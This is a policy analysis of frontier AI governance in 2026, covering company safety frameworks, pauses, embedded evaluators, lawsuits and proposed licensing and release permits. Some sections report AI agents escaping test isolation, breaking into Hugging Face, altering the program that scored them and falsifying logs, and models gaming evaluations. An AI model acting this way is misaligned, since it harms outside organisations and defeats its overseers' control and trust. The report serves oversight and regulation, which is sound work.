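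The policy set thresholds for what a model could do, one of which was the ability to give someone with basic scientific training significant help with a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic tested each new model, and if it could not rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, it had to apply the ASL-3 protections. These included filters that block dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. If the protections weren't ready, the company had promised to pause training or hold back the model. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution.

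Anthropic's safety levels differ from the biosafety levels they were modeled on in two ways. First, a biology laboratory can choose its precautions in advance because it already knows roughly what the microbe can do, whereas a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it, when a dangerous model may already exist. Second, government agencies write the biosafety manual and check registered laboratories against it, but Anthropic wrote its own levels, judged its own models and could change the policy.

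Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and drops the promise to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

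Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a lone pause would mostly give the lead to developers who take less care. The race models give this some support, though in Gan's model one lab slowing down still removes part of the risk. The change also weakens the promise when it would have been most valuable, because the new condition will seldom apply when several developers are close together at the frontier. A company with a comfortable lead would lose little by pausing and might do so without any promise.

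### OpenAI's framework and the clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. Its second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI first used it when launching two of its o-series reasoning models. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model at either level, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. An internal group of safety staff makes recommendations, management decides, and the Foundation's committee can intervene.

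The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more careful than the rival. Anthropic's policy had a similar exception in a footnote well before version 3.0.

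Such clauses sound reasonable for one company but can increase the total risk when several adopt them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each run a 0.1% risk of disaster a year. One drops its safeguards and its risk rises to 1%, bringing the total to 1.3%. The other three respond by relaxing their own safeguards until each has a risk of 0.8%. Each is still more careful than the first company and has added only 0.7 percentage points to a danger that already existed, but the total is now about 3.4%. The least careful developer has in effect set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's requirement to consider the overall risk would prevent this only if OpenAI took into account what the other companies were likely to do next.

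### What the companies held back in 2026

In 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, both kinds of promise were expensive to keep. The companies did hold things back, sometimes at short notice.

| When | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public access to Claude Mythos Preview | No known incident |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
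| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got round internet restrictions |
| September | Meta | A Muse model, delayed over safety and security | No known incident |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal tests |

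OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). News agencies disagree about what prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that bypassed internet controls on 20 September, and the Associated Press to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI gave no date for resuming and said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards.

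The companies paused training and testing only after incidents, but each time they withheld a release, the model had not yet done any known harm outside the company. A plausible reason is that developers have long tested finished models for dangerous abilities, which gave them some warning before release. In OpenAI's internal tests, for example, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Developers had much less warning about what a model might do while they were still training it, so their precautions were weakest at that stage, which was also the one outsiders could see least. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because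 the problem arose much earlier in development.

The withheld releases are better evidence of self-restraint than the pauses, since a company that has just attacked someone else's servers has its own reasons to stop and investigate. But even the withheld releases are hard to interpret. Anthropic still shared Mythos Preview with partner companies. Businesses might not want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions, so OpenAI may have lost less by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than it seems. Meta's account of its delay comes from Zuckerberg. Companies also more readily announce that they withheld a product than that they released one somebody inside wanted to withhold.

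### What they went ahead with

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

The release did not necessarily break OpenAI's framework, which permits the release of a Critical model with adequate safeguards. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group gets the full capabilities. But OpenAI itself defined the Critical level, judged the model against it and decided that the safeguards were adequate. In biotechnology, an applicant can do the first assessment, but a regulator judges the product and decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

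The pauses did not stop the companies from selling the models they already had. In the third quarter, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments and its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Its revenue that quarter was $16.96bn, 47% more than in the second, and most of it came from models it had already released. This growth means that the restraint of 2026 cost the companies fairly little money, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic was careless. The longest pause with a known end lasted several weeks, and no company gave up a product that was already earning money unless a government made it.

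### The appeals to slow down together

The racing models suggest that companies might prefer a slower pace but be unable to choose it alone. Several people inside the industry said roughly this in 2026. Employees appealed for common restraint in a July letter. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, stayed, but he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote both as people doing the work rather than outside critics.

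Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working permanently inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what anyone else did. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right but thought the details needed work. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

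Only the first step was a promise one company could keep alone, and that step doesn't slow anyone down. Amodei thought democracies could slow development only so much because they want to stay ahead of China, and that more ambitious global agreements were unlikely. Agreements between competitors to delay their products could also break competition law unless a government approved them.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It doesn't commit the companies to slowing development, and by December 2026 there was no sign of an agreement between them to do so.

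### What became of the promised evaluators

Within about a month, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' terms differ considerably, as METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI show.

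| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to employees | Much as with a colleague | Pre-approved employees; others through OpenAI |
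| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic also has a lower tier of evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, which do narrower reviews and need the company's approval before they publish.

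Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that its team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a useful right that Apollo negotiated for itself. However, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026), which would tell readers that something was missing but not what it was.

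The other arrangements at OpenAI vary. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also repeats a report that Goodfire kept its independence by turning down an offer from OpenAI of more than $5bn.

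This is less than Altman promised. In September he spoke of "employee-like access", but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who complained that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's pledge, though he is glad it exists, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

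Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, mainly because OpenAI can often choose the assessors' staff and the employees they speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer. The article also reports that in an earlier investigation, after the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers got only six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they found less reliable than a person's. Four months is a great improvement on six days.

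Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of examined procedures, while six people will struggle just to read what a frontier developer produces.

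Bank examiners have the backing of a government that can restrict or close a bank. None of the AI evaluators can stop a training run or a release, though their reports could still embarrass a company, worry its customers or give a regulator something to act on. The nuclear industry's own inspectors had the same limitation and needed the regulator's power to back them up.

### When a promise leads to a lawsuit

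Voluntary promises can have indirect legal force. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the company and the Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

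No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A year earlier, his office had announced that its negotiations with OpenAI would ensure safety came first.

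If California wins, a company that misdescribes its own precautions could lose the profits it made. That would make companies' promises more credible, but it would also give them a good reason to promise less or to write policies full of exceptions. A law that required specific precautions would avoid this, because it would apply even to companies that promised nothing.

### Whether profit overrode the promises

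People who think profit overrides safety can point to the pause pledge. Anthropic had made the most specific promise in the industry, but it removed the part that could have cost it business after rivals had nearly caught up, and no outsider could challenge the change in court. OpenAI also carried out only a reduced version of what Altman had pledged. But if profit always overrode safety, it would be hard to explain why OpenAI shelved a finished model weeks before its planned release, or why Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public before anything had gone wrong.

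The events of 2026 are roughly what you would see from companies that take safety seriously for their own sake but do too little to protect everyone else, so those events don't show that companies restrain themselves adequately. A company that cared only about its own losses would also pause after an accident and hold back its most dangerous products, because a disaster would ruin it too. Like the hypothetical company with no rivals, it could still leave far more risk than society would accept.

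The companies gave up weeks of training and at least one lucrative launch, but where a promise could have left them behind their competitors, they weakened it or had already written an exception. Neither side is therefore right about the record as a whole. Better evidence of restraint would be a developer that stopped for six months while a rival released better models. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust have the power to require such a stop, but neither has yet had to decide whether to use it.

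## Licensing and containing AI development before release

Most of the promises AI companies have made concern the decision to release a model, but a model can do serious harm before then. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A rule requiring permission for release would not have applied to that model. Biotechnology regulations cover this earlier stage through containment rules and licences for dangerous pathogens.

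### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks on their own. Some of the tests measured how well the agents could exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran these with weaker safeguards than its products have. It intended most agents to work separately and many to have no internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and searched other companies' systems for help with the test. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly.

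The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw it, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not know |
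| 27 June | Used their message channel to move through OpenAI's network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | The security team rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Regained internet access, then broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July |

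The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI's staff therefore had the first signs about eight weeks before the company understood what had happened. By then Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion itself, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used and heard that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI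 accidental attack* (2026).

Much of this account relies on information from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the weeks when OpenAI missed the earliest warnings.

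Other developers had similar accidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems from a test environment run by another company. Anthropic apparently learned of these breaches from old records, after a competitor's accident. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing.

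None of these escapes resulted from a decision to release anything, so if microbes had escaped in the same way, each case would probably have counted as an accident in contained use under European law.

### An AI version of the Select Agent Program

Anderson-Samways and Acharya, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2023, thought the Select Agent Program offered a good precedent for licensing AI. Few licensing schemes cover research as well as finished products, and this one does. They recommended that governments:

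- require a licence to develop AI, but only for the highest-risk models, so that the rules don't burden harmless work or entrench the leading companies;
- employ their own inspectors, with continuing training and outside advice;
- combine fixed checklists with case-by-case judgements of risk;
- use several independent safeguards, and slow or pause development when nobody can tell whether the risk is acceptable.

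In 2023, the case for regulating AI development rested partly on speculation. Anderson-Samways and Acharya worried that someone might steal a model before release and, more tentatively, that a model might become dangerous during training. AI agents at several companies have since attacked outsiders during testing, so Anderson-Samways and Acharya's first recommendation now looks much stronger.

| Part of the Select Agent Program | Possible AI version |
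|---|---|
| List of dangerous agents | Models above a threshold of computing power or measured capability |
| Registration | A licence for each developer, and for outside firms that test its models |
| Responsible official | A named person who receives every report of unusual agent behaviour |
| Inspections | Checks on isolation, protection of weights, monitoring and shutdown |
| Restricted experiments | Prior approval for the riskiest training, tests and internal uses |
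| Reports of theft, loss or release | Reports of stolen weights and of agents that exceed their limits |

The licence would have to cover outside testing firms as well as developers, because Anthropic's models escaped from one such firm's test environment.

### Which models would need a licence

A developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it, so regulators can't list dangerous models in advance as they list pathogens. Biologists have a similar difficulty with new organisms. In 2010 a US National Research Council committee considered whether regulators could replace the select agent list by predicting how dangerous a microbe is from its genetic sequence. It concluded that such predictions would not be reliable enough for decades, and perhaps not for a century.

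Computing power partly avoids this problem, because a developer knows before training roughly how many calculations it will use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as methods improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ calculations today and that better methods halve this every year. After three years it would take 1.25 × 10²⁵, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover the model. A lower threshold would cover it, but would also cover many harmless models.

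It would make more sense to use computing power to decide who needs a licence before training starts, and tests at intervals during training to decide how strict the containment must be, than to rely on either measure alone. The model that led the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, so a computing threshold that covered one would probably have covered the other.

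Anderson-Samways and Acharya also suggest flagging features that earlier dangerous models shared, such as unusual size or new kinds of training data. OpenAI's investigation found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch, and that the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. An inspector could also look for such a trend before training ends.

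The rules would also have to specify when a modified model counts as a new one. Similar boundaries have caused trouble in biology, where by 2016 confusion over whether a microbe was on the select agent list had led to the destruction of collections in 13 documented cases. Developers modify their models far more often than the government revises that list.

### What inspectors would check

Unlike a pathogen, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, warns that today's safeguards might fail once agents can understand and plan around them. Some of OpenAI's agents had read the published paper describing their test, and they reasoned about how OpenAI would score them. A good result on a behaviour test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

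Inspecting containment depends less on the model's good behaviour. Inspectors can assume that the model is dangerous, as they would with Ebola virus, and check whether its isolation would hold and whether staff could stop every running copy. They still have to allow for a model that interferes with the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. A separate system that the agents can't reach should therefore store the logs.

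Several independent safeguards would help, but less than one might expect. An agent with a 1-in-10 chance of getting past each of three independent barriers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of escaping. But if 1,200 such agents each try once, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%, and that agent can tell the others how it did it. A single mistake can also weaken several barriers at once. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN panel's finding that isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed in this case.

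Surprise inspections would probably be worthwhile. A study of about 2,250 violations of the select agent rules found that unannounced inspections uncovered more high-risk violations than announced ones. Anderson-Samways and Acharya doubted that surprise would matter as much for AI, since a company can train a model to pass a test whenever the test takes place. They were thinking mainly of tests of the model, but the 2026 breaches also involved poorly secured facilities, and a company can fix poor security before an announced visit.

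AI developers could also use a counterpart to the program's "responsible official". In a laboratory, this person writes the safety plans and must rehearse them at least once a year. OpenAI's leaders handled the July outage without knowing what their colleagues had seen in May. If one official had received all such reports, that person might have closed the gap. Rehearsals could also reveal such gaps early. In 2025, IST ran exercises simulating a loss of control at a frontier developer, and monitoring and response lagged well behind the models' capabilities.

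### Which work would need approval first

Even a registered laboratory needs separate permission for a few kinds of experiments with select agents. The obvious candidates for a similar rule in AI are testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off, training AI agents by rewarding them for attacking computer systems, and deploying a model internally with wide access to the company's own computers.

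A reviewer could have attached useful conditions to the permission for OpenAI's test, such as requiring the company to remove tasks with no known solution or to train agents to stop when they got stuck. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. But the problem is much easier to see afterwards, and a reviewer could well have missed it.

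A more dependable rule would require developers to get new permission before they resume testing after an incident. OpenAI rebuilt the service that had failed on 4 July and resumed testing, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Someone responsible for finding out why the service had failed would at least have had a reason to look for earlier warnings.

For routine internal use of AI agents, a register would be more practical than case-by-case approval. Select agent laboratories keep inventories of their vials, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to keep similar records of their AI agents. Each AI agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose, only the access that purpose requires, and an expiry date. This would make it harder for an AI agent to keep running after the person who started it changes jobs.

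Developers use dangerous tests to find out what a model can do. If these tests needed prior approval and it took months, developers might test less, much as some biologists avoid select agents to escape the paperwork. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving a secure test environment once and letting the developer reuse it.

### What developers would have to report

Laboratories that handle select agents must report exposures inside the laboratory as well as escapes from it. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to report any agent that reaches the internet without permission, contacts agents it should be isolated from or tampers with its own scoring, even if it harms nobody. This would have required OpenAI to report in late May, about six weeks before the attack. A regulator could then have warned other developers, and Anthropic might have searched its records sooner.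 The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

The rule should name specific events rather than ask companies to report whatever seems serious. OpenAI's staff saw the early signs but didn't understand what they meant more broadly, so a duty to report serious incidents would not have led them to report anything in May. A simple list of events would produce many trivial reports, as the biological rule does. Since the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to hide near misses, regulators might also have to penalise concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

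### Staff and borders

Governments have struggled to hire AI experts, who can earn far more at the companies they would inspect. The Select Agent Program shows that a government can recruit capable scientists, many with doctorates. However, one former inspector complained that some colleagues came straight from university and received five days of training. Anderson-Samways and Acharya thought AI inspectors might be harder to find.

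Frontier AI would be easier to inspect in one respect, because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas the Select Agent Program oversees 230 organisations. Placing ten inspectors in each of ten developers, at $1m a year per inspector, would cost a government $100m a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. A levy on developers could easily cover it. Finding independent inspectors would be harder, because qualified people have often worked for one of these companies or hope to. The UN panel lists as one option a system in which developers buy oversight from private supervisors that governments license, but those firms would recruit from the same small group.

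A company can also copy a model's weights to another country far more quickly than it could relocate a BSL-4 laboratory. But training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that are expensive to build and hard to hide. Regulators could therefore bar data centre operators from renting out capacity for a large training run unless the customer has a licence.

This would work less well for testing and internal use, because running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. A developer could train under licence at home and test abroad unless the licence conditions applied to the model's weights in every country. A national licence also wouldn't bind a foreign developer with its own data centres. In September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control and pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body,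 according to dpa-AFX, but the declaration did not create one.

### A supervisor with the power to stop work

The Select Agent Program grew out of terrorist incidents, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspected that strict rules on AI development would also come only after a "warning shot". OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", but the White House accord that followed relies on voluntary promises.

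In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a form of supervision that could start without waiting for a law. Each frontier developer would have an independent team on its premises with an employee's access, independent funding and the authority to halt certain actions. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic lack that authority. The proposal borrows from bank supervision. A bank can't stop paying its supervisors if it dislikes their findings, and supervisors can escalate from questions to warnings to orders.

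Under the proposal, developers would pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop a company from training a model with more than a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents operate outside an isolated test environment.

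On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. Such a supervisor would have had no stake in finishing it and might have stopped it, provided they saw the alert. But the agents took only about three days to get from OpenAI's rebuilt service into Hugging Face, which is too little time for a board to settle a dispute. For containment, the most important part of the proposal is therefore a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend.

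Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with disclosure, a much weaker measure. Each developer would publish who can stop its work and who can override them, how long each model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule for which checks must be complete before the next major step. A company could do this alone within days, without slowing down or telling its rivals what its models can do. The two times would show whether it was building new models faster than anyone could check the old ones.

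Someone outside the company has to hold the power to stop its work, so the next step would be a contract granting that power. A developer that accepted this alone might fall behind, so the power to stop training or release would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed. There is a precedent in banking. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members and could suspend or expel those that failed. A contract would also give supervisors practical experience while legislators wrote the law.

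Starting with publication is weak because a company could honestly publish that no outsider can stop it, then carry on as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors and customers would punish a company for this, but they admit this may not happen. Three of the four also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Even a supervisor with authority may hesitate to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

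They want a law eventually because a contract binds only the companies that sign it. A developer could withdraw if a halt threatened years of work, or move the work to a country the contract doesn't cover. A laboratory can't leave the Select Agent Program and keep its anthrax. An AI law would need a similar rule that a developer that gave up its licence could no longer train or run the models the licence had covered.

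## Release permits for frontier AI

A licence to train and test dangerous models would still let the developer decide when to sell one. A company with a new medicine or a genetically engineered maize variety has to wait for a regulator to make that decision. As of December 2026, no law appears to give any regulator the same power over a frontier model.

### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to disclose what it knows, submit to an outside audit, or get permission before release. The main laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure.

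| Law | What the developer must do | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission, test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk (more than 10²⁵ calculations in training) | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new model by the time of release, report critical incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the heaviest duties apply above $500m in annual revenue | $1m per violation |
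| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Similar large developers | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

The EU's law is the strictest of these. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, tell the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. But a developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval, whereas a seed company in the EU needs written consent before it plants even a trial plot of a genetically modified crop.

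The size of the penalties also matters. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a penalty of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2bn, while California's $1m penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue.

New York came closer to restricting release. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have been the first to judge that risk. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

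Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would get some protection from lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, so a developer could release a model without it. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315, and nothing suggests that it lets a regulator block a release.

There is no federal release permit either. Mark and Scher (2025) concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that no federal agency had the authority to restrict frontier models in general, and that Congress would have to grant it. The White House accord is voluntary. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the government imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw the model in June 2026, with much the same effect as a recall.

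### Proposals for approval in advance

Several researchers have worked out what a permit might look like, usually starting from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The regulator requires the firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. Each power strengthens the other, because firms follow the testing rules closely when a bad result can block their product. None of the laws in the table meets this definition.

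Researchers disagree about what the regulator should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, recommends requiring approval for the general-purpose model itself, because a fault there can spread to every product that other companies build on it. It also recommends a separate approval for high-risk applications. The AI Now Institute (2024) thinks the FDA's approach works best for a finished application, such as a program that reads medical scans, and that the underlying model may pose intractable problems for it.

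Both institutes like that premarket review puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out that the manufacturer must prove safety before selling a product, whereas ordinary enforcement often comes long after the harm. AI Now's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says that industry leaders were also calling for stronger standards in 2023. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both publicly supported some form of approval regulation that year.

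Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the most detailed procedure, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would cover any model that its developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The developer would need one approval to start training and another to deploy the model. Between the two approvals, the regulator would write a "certification basis", a list of everything the developer must show before release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each item.

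Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at biology and writing software. The developer wants to sell access through its own servers and perhaps publish the weights later. Its permit application would run into a different difficulty at each step.

### The evidence the developer files

The developer first files its evidence, including a description of the model and its training data, the planned safeguards, and the results of the agreed experiments. A drug company would file similar evidence, but it would also name a disease and show that the drug helps patients with it. It is unclear what the AI developer should name instead of a disease.

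In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026), Wang, Selbst and colleagues think there is no good way to evaluate a general-purpose model as a whole. A hiring program has a known job, so an evaluator can check how often it does that job correctly. A single general-purpose model might write children's stories, draft contracts and find bugs. These uses have little in common except technical features of the model, such as the computing power used in training, which is a poor guide to any particular harm. Wang and colleagues expect rules for the model itself to be broad but shallow, and would regulate its uses instead.

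This objection is strong against a permit that certifies a model as safe in general, but much weaker against one that covers a short list of catastrophes. Someone who wants help making a pathogen doesn't need a regulated application, and the danger comes from what the model can do. The certification basis could therefore include a line such as "the model does not give a person with basic training significant help in making a biological weapon". Aircraft regulators similarly require evidence that the wings will hold, without trying to predict every journey.

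A list of known dangers can leave out the one that matters. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, in which regulators didn't consider a large enough fall in house prices. For most drugs, by contrast, toxicologists know which harms to look for, and liver damage is among the first they check. An AI regulator would have to add to its list after every serious incident, and would sometimes learn of a danger only after it had caused harm.

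The narrower permit also leaves out any assessment of benefits. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for particular patients, so it can approve a very toxic drug for a deadly cancer. A regulator that looked only at catastrophes would have no good way to decide how much risk to allow from a generally useful model, so a legislature would have to set that limit.

### Independent tests

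The regulator shouldn't rely only on the developer's results. *Certified Safe* warns that an applicant might misreport its experiments to get approved faster, even if its model is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends outside audits for this reason, and says they have consistently proved better than self-assessment across industries.

An honest auditor can still miss a danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. Red teams, who test a model by attacking it, mostly look for failures they have already thought of.

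A flawed test is still useful. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would pass 840 models, 30 of them dangerous. The chance that an approved model is dangerous would be 1 in 28, compared with 1 in 10 without the test.

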